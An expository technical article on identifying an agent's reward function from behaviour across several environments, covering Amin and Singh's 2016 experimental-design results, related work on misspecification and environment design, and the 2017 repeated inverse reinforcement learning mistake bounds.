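# Amin and Singh on identifying reward functions from behaviour in several environments

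## Why behaviour in one environment does not reveal the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The examples of IRL in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) include a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse, and a driver who can steer a car well but would struggle to explain the trade-offs she is making.

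If the mouse is in a maze, the squares are the states, and its moves (a step in some direction, or staying put) are the actions. Transition probabilities describe where each action leads from each square, including the effect of walls. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses for each step of delay. At γ = 0.8, a pellet two steps later is worth 0.64 of a pellet now. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor together make up an environment. An environment plus a reward function is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward from wherever the mouse starts.

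Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal in a known environment. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two reasons. Rewards might help to model how people and animals learn, and an engineer could give an inferred reward to a learning algorithm to build an agent that behaves well in the same domain. The policy alone is a poor substitute for the reward in either case. A policy for one maze is a list of moves in that maze, so one new wall can make it useless, even though the mouse in the maze still likes cheese.

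Infinitely many rewards fit any one policy, and more data of the same sort will not help identify the right one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), trace this observation to Russell in 1998 and stress that it holds even for a learner with perfect information about the optimal behaviour.

### The set of rewards that fit

Suppose there are d states, and write the reward as a list R of d numbers, one per state. For each action a, let Pa be a table whose row for state s holds the probabilities of landing in each state after taking a in s. Let Pπ be the table that takes, for each state, the row of the action that policy π picks there. Ng and Russell's result is that π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

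(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The inequality is easiest to read from the right. I is the identity matrix, and the inverse (I − γPπ)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + γPπ + γ²Pπ² + …, so multiplying it by R adds the current reward to the discounted rewards expected at each later step. The result is the value of each state to an agent that follows π forever. Multiplying these values by Pπ gives the expected value of the next state under the policy's action, and multiplying them by Pa gives the same for action a. Each row corresponds to a state, and the inequality holds for every row, so in no state would departing from the policy for one step lead to a higher expected value.

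Single departures are enough because the Bellman equations tie the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition from these equations. An optimal action maximises R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. R(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, and γ is positive, so both drop out and only the expected values of the next states need to be compared.

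The smallest example is a mouse with two rooms. In each room it can stay or switch, and it always heads for room 2 and stays there. Room 2 is then worth R(2)/(1 − γ) and room 1 is worth R(1) + γR(2)/(1 − γ). The difference is R(2) − R(1), so the condition for this behaviour to be optimal is R(2) ≥ R(1). Apart from the units and the possibility that the mouse is indifferent, there is nothing more to learn about the reward. If there are three rooms, each one step from the others, and the mouse always heads for room 3, the condition becomes R(3) ≥ R(1) and R(3) ≥ R(2). This doesn't determine how rooms 1 and 2 compare, so the rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and (0.9, 0, 1) all fit the behaviour.

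Once the learner knows the environment and the policy, R is the only unknown in the condition. Each row is therefore a linear inequality in R, satisfied by the reward functions on one side of a plane through the origin. Amin and Singh also bound every reward between a minimum and a maximum. The reward functions that satisfy all these constraints form the consistent set K, a convex polytope, meaning a flat-sided solid that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The zero reward always belongs to K, since putting R = 0 into the condition gives 0 ≥ 0.

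Ng and Russell chose a point in K by a rule of thumb. The rule favours the reward under which the observed actions outperform the next-best actions by the largest total margin, minus a penalty on large rewards. This is reasonable, but it does not shrink K. Amin and Singh instead try to shrink K by observing the same agent in more environments. A reward must fit the behaviour in every environment, so the set of consistent rewards is the intersection of the sets for each environment.

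### What no observation can settle

K cannot shrink to a single point. Amin and Singh begin by separating the ambiguity that will always remain, which they call representational unidentifiability, from the ambiguity that better experiments remove, which they call experimental unidentifiability.

The representational part starts with units. Call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same optimal policies in every environment on the same states, whatever the actions, transitions and discount factor. Then αR + c is behaviourally equivalent to R for any positive number α and any constant c added to all states. Scaling by α multiplies the left side of Ng and Russell's condition by a positive number, which cannot change its sign. As for c, an agent that receives c in every state for ever finds every state worth c/(1 − γ). Wherever an action leads, this part of the value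 is the same, so it cancels in the subtraction Pπ − Pa. (A negative α would reverse the inequality, a detail that matters below.)

Amin and Singh therefore represent each family of equivalent rewards by one standard form, obtained by subtracting the smallest entry and dividing by the gap between the largest and the smallest. The reward (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1, 2, 3) after subtracting 1, and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) after dividing by 3. They also prove the converse, that rewards with different standard forms are not equivalent. Experiments are worth running because the optimal policies of such rewards differ in at least one environment. Equivalent rewards must have the same optimal policies in every environment, so two rewards are not equivalent merely because they differ by potential shaping, a change to the reward that preserves the optimal policy in a particular environment.

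Constant rewards need separate treatment because no number of experiments can rule them out. If an agent's reward is the same everywhere, every policy is optimal for it, including the one the learner observes. The zero reward, for example, is therefore consistent with any behaviour in any environment.

No algorithm can always report "indifferent" when the agent is indifferent and the right reward otherwise. An indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like an agent with some definite reward R, and the algorithm would then have to give two different answers to the same evidence. Amin and Singh therefore define identification with an exception. An algorithm succeeds if it returns a reward equivalent to the true one whenever the true reward is not constant. If the true reward is constant, meaning the agent is indifferent, the algorithm may return anything. This exception seems reasonable,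 since people who study an agent's motives usually believe that it has some.

### The agent that walks to x

Amin and Singh illustrate the remaining problem, experimental unidentifiability, with a walled grid. The agent can step in four directions or stay where it is, and from every square it takes a shortest path to a square marked x, where it stops. The obvious explanation is that only x carries a reward, but the same paths could also occur if a second square, y, carried a smaller one. An agent that values both would still end up at x, and where several shortest paths exist it would take one that passes through y.

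Changing the walls distinguishes the two explanations. In a second layout, the agent's behaviour shows that y does carry a reward. (The simplest such layout would seal off x, so that an agent that cared only about x would have no reason to seek out y.) A further layout indicates the size of that reward, because the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

In the boundary case, suppose that the discount factor is 0.8, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, and that no other square carries a reward. Walking 11 steps to x and staying there is worth 0.8¹¹ × R(x), times a factor for staying for ever. Walking 4 steps to y and staying there is worth 0.8⁴ × R(y), times the same factor. If the agent prefers y, then R(y) is at least 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, of R(x). This layout gives only that lower bound. The original layout can give an upper bound but not a lower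 one, because there the agent leaves even y to go to x. If x were three steps from y in that layout, leaving would make sense only if R(y) were at most 0.8², or 0.64, of R(x).

Some layouts reveal more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds with the same reward features and different layouts. Behaviour in one is consistent with a strictly larger set of rewards than behaviour in the other. A reward learned only in the less revealing grid can fail in the other, while a reward learned in the more revealing grid works in both. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that randomise their actions. They find that demonstrations in one environment inform the learner about only some components of the reward, and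 that it learns nothing about the others however many demonstrations it collects there.

### When the model of the agent is wrong

The bound of 0.21 and the later results on several environments all assume that the learner knows each environment's transitions and discount factor, that the agent has the same reward in every environment, and that the agent behaves optimally in a sense the learner knows. For Amin and Singh, optimal behaviour maximises discounted reward exactly. Cao and colleagues and Villin and colleagues assume an entropy-regularised expert, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

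The last assumption is the most worrying, at least when the agent is a person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when the learner assumes one model of how rewards produce behaviour and the agent follows another. They call the assumed model robust to this error if the learner still infers a reward with the right optimal policies. The assumption that the agent is exactly optimal is not robust to any alternative model. A learner who assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, still recovers the right optimal policies from any agent that tries every action and favours the optimal ones. If the learner assumes an entropy-regularised expert and wants to rank all policies correctly, the only error it can tolerate is in the size of the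 bonus for randomness, because that error only rescales the reward.

Errors about the environment are worse. Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error in the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike. They show that with any of these models, even a small mistake in the discount factor or transition probabilities makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5. These worst-case theorems allow the reward to depend on the state, action and next state together, so they do not automatically apply to Amin and Singh's rewards, which depend only on the state.

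The grid shows that a learner can get the simpler rewards wrong too. Suppose y is worth a quarter of x and the agent's discount factor is 0.8. The agent will choose y when x is at least seven steps farther away than y, and x when the gap is six steps or fewer. From these choices, a learner with the right discount factor correctly concludes that y is worth between 0.21 and 0.26 of x, but a learner who believes the discount factor is 0.9 concludes that y is worth between 0.48 and 0.53 of x. The agent's choices in every further maze of this kind, with two prizes at different distances, will be consistent with the mistaken conclusion. More environments therefore make the second learner more confident in an answer that is wrong by a factor of two.

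A different kind of environment could expose the mistake. In it, the agent chooses between staying at y for good and a gamble with a 30% chance of staying at x for good and otherwise an empty square. Delay does not affect this choice. The agent takes the gamble, so y is worth at most 0.3 of x, which contradicts the earlier bound of 0.48. With all other squares at zero, only the constant reward now fits all the observed behaviour. When K shrinks to that one reward, the learner has good reason to suspect the model.

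Data from one environment may never give such a warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy which gives every action some probability is exactly what an entropy-regularised expert would do under some reward. The learner will therefore always find a reward, but it may not be the agent's own. Fitting several environments is harder, because one reward has to explain the behaviour in all of them. This can reveal an error, but none of these papers proves that extra environments correct it. Skalse and Abate analyse one environment at a time, and they credit Cao and colleagues with using several to reduce ambiguity, which is a different problem. Villin and colleagues do extend their guarantees for several environments to an expert that departs from the assumed model, but with an additional error proportional to how far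 the expert falls short of optimal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, go further and drop the known model altogether. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour, biases included. Their first theorem is that for any reward and any policy, some planner connects the two, namely the planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. So behaviour alone rules out no reward. They present this as a third kind of unidentifiability, in addition to Amin and Singh's two, and a worse one, because watching the agent in many tasks does not necessarily resolve it. The theorem concerns a single environment, but it extends directly to several, because the planner can return, in each environment, whatever the agent did there.

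A preference for simple explanations may not rule out such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they find that several absurd pairs come close to the minimum. One combines a zero reward with a planner that ignores rewards. Another combines a short-sighted planner with a reward for doing whatever the policy prescribes. Observing several environments helps against this second pair, since a planner that looks only at immediate reward ignores walls. If an agent turns left at a junction in one maze and right at the same junction in another, the pair cannot explain its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. This claim is weaker, because a sensible account could be long and still be the shortest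 way to produce the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann's most damaging example does not depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward together fit the behaviour, they still fit when both are reversed. An agent that likes x and plans well becomes an agent that hates x and reliably picks the plan that is worst by its own reward. The two explanations are about equally simple, and they predict the same steps in every possible maze. The two rewards also differ by more than units, because αR + c is equivalent to R only for positive α. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply these. Amin and Singh's premise that the agent behaves optimally is a strong normative assumption, and it rules out the agent that hates x.

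## Amin and Singh 2016: choosing the environments in which an agent is observed

If several rewards fit what an agent has done so far, an experimenter can look for an environment in which those rewards predict different behaviour. Amin and Singh study this choice in two settings, one where the experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely and one where the experimenter must choose from a fixed set of environments.

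### An experimenter who can build anything

The algorithm for the unrestricted experimenter needs only two actions. If the agent has more, the experimenter makes the others duplicates of these two. The algorithm first finds the state with the highest reward. The experimenter divides the states into pairs, and in each pair, as in the example of the mouse with two rooms, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state. If the agent prefers s to its partner s′, then R(s) ≥ R(s′). All the pairs fit into one environment because no action leads out of a pair, and the agent's policy contains a choice for every state, so a single environment eliminates half the candidates. The experimenter pairs the remaining states in a new environment and repeats the process, as in a knockout tournament, until one state is left. A second tournament finds the state with the lowest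 reward.

In the standard form, the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, so the task is to find where the reward of every other state lies between them. The experimenter makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state s, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. From the next step onwards, staying gives a reward of R(s) per step, and the gamble gives an average of p per step. So the agent stays if R(s) is above p and gambles if it is below.

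The reward of s is therefore the value of p at which the agent is indifferent between staying and gambling, and a binary search can find it. Suppose R(s) = 0.3. At p = 0.5 the agent gambles, so R(s) is at most 0.5. At p = 0.25 it stays, so R(s) is at least 0.25. At p = 0.375 it gambles again, so R(s) is at most 0.375. Each choice halves the interval. Every state can have its own p, so one sequence of environments can run the searches for all states at once.

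Each tournament takes about log₂ d environments and the binary search takes about log₂(1/ε), where ε is the largest acceptable error in any state's reward, so the total is O(log(d/ε)). With d = 100 states, each tournament takes 7 environments, as the candidates fall from 100 to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. With ε = 0.01, the binary search also takes 7, because seven halvings shrink an interval of length 1 to 1/128. The total for two tournaments and the search is 21 environments. This can be reduced to 14 by running both tournaments in the same environments, which works because the first round splits the states into winners and losers, and some lowest-reward state must be among the losers.

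Amin and Singh also use the gamble for the hardest case in their proof that rewards with different standard forms are not equivalent. If two rewards are equal at the best and worst states but are 0.3 and 0.6 at s, a gamble with p = 0.45 distinguishes them.

As with the earlier gamble on x, delay does not affect these choices, so the learner can be wrong about γ and still get the right answer. But the result depends heavily on how the agent treats probabilities, and people tend to underweight moderate and large ones. Someone who treats a 60% chance as if it were 50% will be indifferent between that gamble and a state worth 0.5, so the algorithm will record the state's value as 0.6. The algorithm also cannot recover from an agent's mistake. If the agent stays by mistake at p = 0.5 when s is worth 0.3, the algorithm will test only probabilities above 0.5 from then on.

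Although there are only 21 environments, the learner also needs many observations. Amin and Singh assume here that it sees the agent's whole policy in each environment. If it saw only what the agent did from one starting state, each run would settle just one of the more than 800 comparisons that the environments contain.

### Choosing from a limited menu

Amin and Singh accept that an experimenter who can choose any environment is unrealistic. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't give a mouse a 45% chance of appearing in its favourite corner. Their second setting restricts the experimenter to a given set of environments. Some ambiguity about the reward function may then remain even if the experimenter tries them all. The aim is to get most of the available information from a small number of environments.

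Amin and Singh measure progress by the volume of K, the set of rewards consistent with everything observed so far. The volume can be weighted by a prior if some rewards are more plausible than others. Before each experiment, the learner checks every available environment and every way the agent might behave there under some reward still in K. Each possible behaviour would eliminate part of K. The learner scores each environment by the smallest volume that any of these behaviours would eliminate, since at least that much is guaranteed, and picks the environment with the highest score.

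Suppose that 100 equally plausible rewards remain. In maze A, 90 of them predict that the agent turns left and 10 that it turns right. In maze B, the split is 50–50. Observing the agent in maze A could eliminate 90 rewards but is guaranteed to eliminate only 10. Observing it in maze B eliminates 50 whichever way it turns, so the learner picks B.

This rule is greedy, meaning it looks only one experiment ahead. Greedy rules can do badly when experiments are useful only in combination, but here the eliminated volume is submodular. It has diminishing returns, so running other experiments first never increases the volume that an experiment eliminates. A new experiment eliminates the rewards in K that conflict with the new behaviour. If the learner had run it earlier, when K was larger, it would have eliminated all of those rewards and perhaps others.

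Now take the best possible strategy with n environments, and let OPTₙ be the volume that it can guarantee to eliminate. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy rule eliminates at least OPTₙ − ε after

B = n ln(V/ε)

environments, where V is an upper bound on the volume of all the rewards allowed at the start and ε is now a volume.

The proof tracks the gap between OPTₙ and what the greedy rule has eliminated so far. Suppose no environment guaranteed a cut of at least 1/n of the gap. Then every environment would have a possible outcome that cuts less than that. Even if the best strategy met exactly these outcomes, it would have to eliminate OPTₙ with n environments. (If no single reward could produce all the outcomes, they would eliminate everything, which is enough.) But by diminishing returns, n cuts that are each smaller than 1/n of the gap can't close it. So some environment guarantees a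 cut of at least 1/n of the gap, and the greedy rule picks one at least as good. Each choice multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 1/n, so after B environments it is at most OPTₙ e^(−B/n), which gives the bound. With n = 10, 46 greedy choices bring the gap below 1% of OPTₙ.

In *Interactive Submodular Set Cover*, Guillory and Bilmes (2010) developed this style of proof for a finite list of hypotheses. They assume that the truth is on the list and that the answers contain no noise, and they describe these assumptions as limiting. Amin and Singh extend the argument to infinitely many rewards but keep both assumptions.

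Despite the logarithm, the bound can be weak when there are many states, because volume is then a poor measure of uncertainty. With 100 states, trimming 5% off the range of each reward leaves 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 0.6%. A learner could therefore eliminate 99% of V and still know almost nothing about any particular state's reward. For the guarantee to reach the volume of a box 1% as wide as the original in every direction, ε must be about V/100¹⁰⁰. Then ln(V/ε) is 100 × ln 100, or about 460, so under the theorem, the greedy rule could need 460 times as many environments as the best strategy. K can also be thin in one direction and wide in others. For example, its volume is zero if the observations imply that two states have equal rewards, however little the learner knows about the other rewards.

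The theorem's bound also does not strictly cover the program Amin and Singh implemented. Computing the guaranteed cut exactly is infeasible in general, so the program draws 1,000 rewards at random from K and 10 mazes at random, and picks the best of the 10 mazes. These come from about 10⁵⁴ possible mazes, since a 10×10 grid has 180 places for an internal wall. The sample of rewards can also miss a behaviour that would eliminate very little, and the guaranteed cut depends on such behaviours. The procedure therefore has to be justified by how well it works.

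### The maze simulation

Amin and Singh tested the procedure on 10×10 mazes in which the experimenter controls only the walls. In each of 20 runs, one random square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the other 94 were worth nothing. The agent's discount factor was 0.8. The error is the largest difference between the estimated and the true reward on any square.

To test how well a learner can do with a single environment, Amin and Singh generated 100 random mazes and combined each with several settings of Ng and Russell's rule for picking a reward from K. Even the best combination had an average error above 5. A learner who ignored the agent and guessed 5 for every square would have done better, with an error of exactly 5.

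Observing the agent in several environments worked much better, even when they were chosen at random. One random method placed each wall with probability 0.5, and another varied the density of walls between rows and columns. After 25 mazes, the better of the two had an error of 0.97. The greedy method matched that after 16 mazes and had an error of 0.27 after 25. Its 10 candidate mazes came from the same distribution as the second random method's mazes, so the difference between the greedy method and that one is due to selection.

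A learner that values the main prize correctly but misses the small ones completely has an error of 1. The average error of 0.97 therefore suggests that random mazes often failed to reveal the small prizes, although the results varied a lot between runs (the standard error was 0.24). The random methods also seemed to stop improving. Amin and Singh suggest that these methods had already extracted everything that typical mazes could reveal.

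The errors depend on how each method chose a reward from K, as well as on the size of K. Every method finished by choosing one reward with an extension of Ng and Russell's rule, whose penalty favours estimates with many zeros. This penalty probably reduced the errors, because the true rewards were mostly zeros. The comparison is still fair because the penalty helped all the methods, but an error of 0.27 might be hard to match for an agent whose reward is small but nonzero almost everywhere.

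### Choosing the environment where the estimate does worst

Volume counts every disagreement between rewards, including those that would never affect behaviour in any environment the learner can choose. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by performance instead. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards. For each environment, it finds the best policy for the average reward, then calculates how far that policy would fall short, on average, if another plausible reward were the true one. The learner next observes the expert in the environment with the largest expected shortfall.

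Their first test is a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and several lava squares worth −1. The learner can rearrange obstacles and sees two of the expert's paths in each maze. After three mazes it had found all three goals and most of the lava. Learners that saw one fixed maze three times, or three random mazes, did not find all the goals, because the expert kept going to the nearest one. The chosen mazes forced the expert towards goals the learner didn't yet know about, much as sealing off x in the earlier grid would show whether the agent cares about y. In another version of the task, eight random mazes were still not enough.

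The evidence from continuous control is more mixed. In these tasks the expert steers a simulated body, and the environments differ either in gravity and features of the body or in the walls of a continuous maze. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations. The table gives scores, with standard errors, in 10 test environments from which the learner had no demonstrations. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert. The methods in the first three rows learn a reward in the same basic way, and the method in the last row copies the expert's behaviour directly.

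| Kleine Buening and colleagues: source of demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 | −86 ± 5 |
| Random environments | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 |
| One environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 | −97 ± 5 |
| One environment, imitation | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 | 75 ± 4 |

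On Hopper, observing the agent in several environments has a clear benefit over observing it in one, but the benefit of choosing those environments is unclear. Random environments did slightly better than chosen ones on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and on the maze and Swimmer the advantage of chosen environments is less than twice its standard error. Choosing also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies that the learner must compute grows with the square of the number of rounds.

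The results on Swimmer and Ant show that learning a reward is not always the best way to transfer behaviour. On Swimmer, the imitating policies happened to be very robust to changes in gravity and body shape, and they outscored the expert. On Ant, every method that learned a reward did worse than random behaviour. The underlying reward-learning algorithm was already known to fail on the standard version of this task, and it still failed with better demonstrations.

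### When choosing helps

The results are probably mixed because choice matters only if some environments on the menu are much more informative than others. Villin and colleagues tested this with menus of 10 environments that they built. When all 10 revealed the same things about the reward, it made no difference how the learner selected them. When all were about equally different from one another, a learner that chose did little better than one that cycled through the menu. Choosing helped when some environments were much more informative than others. After 100 demonstrations from such a menu, the worst shortfall in 1,000 new environments was 0.126 for their method, 0.165 for Kleine Buening and colleagues' and 0.196 for cycling.

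Their learner estimates how sensitive the expert's policy in each environment is to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain, and picks the environment where this sensitivity is greatest. Unlike Amin and Singh's theorem, their guarantee allows for noise in individual demonstrations. After the learner warms up by cycling through the menu, the worst shortfall on the menu falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent components of the reward the menu can reveal, not on the number of environments. This helps with long menus that have a lot of repetition, although a longer menu still means a longer warm-up.

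Here too, the version without the guarantee works best. Choosing from 100 random mazes, a learner that skipped the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100. With the warm-up, the learner needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up.

This learner often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Such mazes can still be informative because Villin and colleagues' expert is entropy-regularised. In an open maze with no reachable goal, it takes each action equally often, which shows the learner that all the squares within reach have the same reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, regard unsolvable mazes as useless and consider it an advantage of their rule that it tends to avoid them.

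### A teacher who already knows the reward

The choice of environment also matters for other kinds of evidence. In *CRED* (2026), a robot selects an environment, generates two paths through it and asks a person which one they prefer. The same path can cross different terrain in different environments, so the choice of environment affects what the robot can learn from the answer.

Such questions don't remove the need for more than one environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that one environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback, including comparisons between any two paths. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the amount of lava on a path. Suppose the paths in one environment never differ in some combination of features, but the paths in another do. Changing the reward along that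 combination leaves every comparison in the first environment unchanged, but a large enough change reverses a comparison in the second. For instance, if the first maze has no lava, nobody can learn how bad lava is from feedback in that maze.

The accompanying algorithm is greedy, like Amin and Singh's. It lists all the constraints on the reward that feedback in the training environments could provide, then repeatedly adds the environment that supplies the most constraints not yet covered. It then selects pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. The main test used 50 small gridworlds with the same reward, 10 of which were held out. Rewards learned from the selected feedback produced optimal behaviour in all the held-out grids, while rewards learned from the same amount of randomly drawn feedback did not.

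With demonstrations, the algorithm used 4.3 gridworlds on average, so a few environments can be enough. But random selection used only 5.2. The two methods also took different feedback from each gridworld, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing environments.

The more important difference from Amin and Singh is that the algorithm is for a teacher who knows the true reward and wants to convey it. The teacher can therefore calculate in advance which constraints each environment will supply. Amin and Singh's learner must choose an environment before knowing how the agent will behave there, so its greedy rule is based on the least informative outcome that any reward still in K could produce.

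## Amin, Jiang and Singh 2017: counting mistakes over a sequence of tasks

A machine that works for a person usually can't choose its tasks the way an experimenter can choose the next maze for a mouse. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore consider a learner that acts on a human's behalf in one task after another. The human corrects it when it acts badly. The learner no longer has to work out the human's reward, and it succeeds if it seldom needs correcting.

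### A private reward and a known one

Each task consists of an environment and a task reward R, and the learner knows both. The human also has a private reward θ*, which stays the same in every task, and acts optimally for the sum θ* + R. In Amin and colleagues' example, R rewards parallel parking, while θ* covers good driving in general, such as courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers. A learner that maximised R alone would sometimes park where the human would not, for example by boxing in other cars.

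The known task reward R fixes the scale of θ*. In the 2016 paper, doubling every reward didn't change behaviour. Here, doubling θ* changes the trade-off between θ* and R. Suppose the human won't box in a neighbour for a task reward of 1 but will for 3. The penalty for boxing someone in is then between 1 and 3. Doubling θ* would double that penalty, so the human would no longer box in a neighbour for a task reward between the old penalty and the new one.

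Adding a constant to θ* still doesn't affect behaviour, but any other change to θ* affects it in some task. If θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, set R = −θ′. A human with private reward θ′ is then indifferent between all policies, but a human with θ still prefers some states to others. Amin and colleagues remove the constant by fixing the reward of one reference state at zero. They also assume all private rewards lie between −1 and 1.

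The 2016 exception for indifferent agents is no longer necessary, because a human with a constant θ* acts only on R. Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that hates x and plans perversely can also be detected, as long as R is part of what the human wants, because such an agent would work against R too.

### Finding θ* with chosen tasks

A learner that can choose its tasks needs only one environment. In every state except the reference state, one action keeps the human in place and the other moves them to the reference state, which they cannot leave. Staying in a state s earns θ*(s) + R(s) per step and leaving earns nothing, so the human stays if θ*(s) is above −R(s) and leaves if it is below. The learner can therefore find θ*(s) by binary search, as in the 2016 algorithm, but it adjusts the task reward R(s) instead of the odds of a gamble.

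The task starts in a random state, so one demonstration reveals the human's choice in every state, and the searches run in parallel. Finding every state's reward to within ε therefore takes O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. Seven are enough for a precision of 0.01. The extra rounds that the 2016 algorithm needed to find the best and worst states are unnecessary here because the task reward sets the scale. However, the human must weigh an arbitrary list of task rewards exactly against private values, for every state at once.

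### When an adversary chooses the tasks

Now suppose an adversary chooses each environment and task reward, perhaps after studying everything the learner has done so far. The learner proposes a policy. If the policy's value under θ* + R is within ε of the best possible, the human accepts it and the learner gets no further information. Otherwise, the learner has made a mistake, and the human demonstrates an optimal policy.

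The learner may never identify θ* under these rules. If the adversary repeats one task forever, the learner sees at most one demonstration, and many private rewards are consistent with it. But the learner can copy that demonstration and make no more mistakes. To cause more mistakes, the adversary has to offer unfamiliar tasks, and each mistake gives the learner a demonstration that rules out some rewards.

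Amin and colleagues turn this into a bound with the ellipsoid algorithm, a method from linear programming. The learner keeps a set of candidate rewards of dimension d, the number of states other than the reference state. (If rewards are weighted sums of features, d is the number of features, and the number of states doesn't matter.) The set starts as the smallest ball that contains every reward between −1 and 1. In each task, the learner does the following:

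1. It takes the centre c of the set and proposes the best policy for c + R.
2. If the human accepts, it leaves the set alone.
3. If the human demonstrates a better policy, it cuts the set in two with a plane through c and keeps the half that contains θ*.
4. It draws the smallest ellipsoid around that half, whose centre is the next c.

The demonstration shows which half to keep. A policy's state occupancy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state, and its value is the average of the rewards, weighted by these shares. Write x for the occupancies of the learner's policy and x* for those of the human's. The learner's policy was best for c + R, so (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0. By the human's standard it fell short by more than ε, so (θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε. Subtracting one from the other removes R:

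(θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

The learner undervalued the states where the human spends more time than it does, relative to the states where the human spends less. The plane through c perpendicular to x* − x separates the rewards that correct this error from those that make it worse.

The number of mistakes depends on how fast the set shrinks and how small it can get. By a standard result, each new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the last. With d = 10, that guarantees a reduction of only 4.4%, because the ellipsoid drawn around the remaining half includes extra volume that offsets most of the cut.

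The set can't shrink indefinitely, because no cut removes rewards close to θ*. A discarded reward θ has (θ − c)·(x* − x) < 0, so (θ* − θ)·(x* − x) > ε. The absolute values of the entries of x* − x add up to at most 2, so θ must differ from θ* by more than ε/2 in at least one state. The set therefore always contains every allowed reward that is within ε/2 of θ* in all states. Even when θ* is at a corner of the allowed range, those rewards include a ball of radius ε/4.

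The starting ball has radius √d, so the volume can fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. Each mistake lowers the logarithm of the volume by at least 1/(2(d+1)), so the number of mistakes M satisfies

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this bound allows about 1,065 mistakes, regardless of the number of tasks. However, it doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. The learner can perform familiar tasks for years without a mistake and still make one on an unfamiliar task.

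The algorithm probably makes fewer mistakes than this in practice, since it ignores much of the information in each demonstration. A demonstration shows that the human's policy is better than every other policy, but the algorithm uses only a weakened form of the comparison with its own policy. Amin and colleagues report no experiments, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### From d² to d

Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes. Their adversary draws each state's private reward at random between −1 and 1. Each task offers a choice between one state and an option worth zero, with R set so that, given everything revealed so far, either choice is equally likely to be right. Any learner is therefore wrong about half the time. Revealing the right choice halves the range of possible private rewards for that state, and the adversary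 moves on to the next. It repeats this pass over all d states until the ranges are so narrow that a wrong choice loses less than ε in reward. This takes about log₂(1/ε) passes, with about d/2 mistakes in each.

These are the same binary searches the learner ran when it chose the tasks, except that it now learns the answer for only one state from each task, instead of for all d states from one demonstration.

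For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the proof guarantees only 5 mistakes, a long way from 1,065. Most of the difference comes from the ellipsoids, and a different choice of centre removes the extra factor of d. Suppose the learner keeps the exact remaining set and acts on its centroid, or centre of mass. A theorem proved by Grünbaum in 1960, which *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) restates, says that any cut through the centroid leaves at most 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the volume. The margin around θ* is the same as before. The set starts as a cube of width 2 and always contains a cube of width ε/2, so there are at most

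d ln(4/ε)/0.459 ≈ 2.2 d ln(4/ε)

mistakes. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 that is 80, and the order matches the lower bound.

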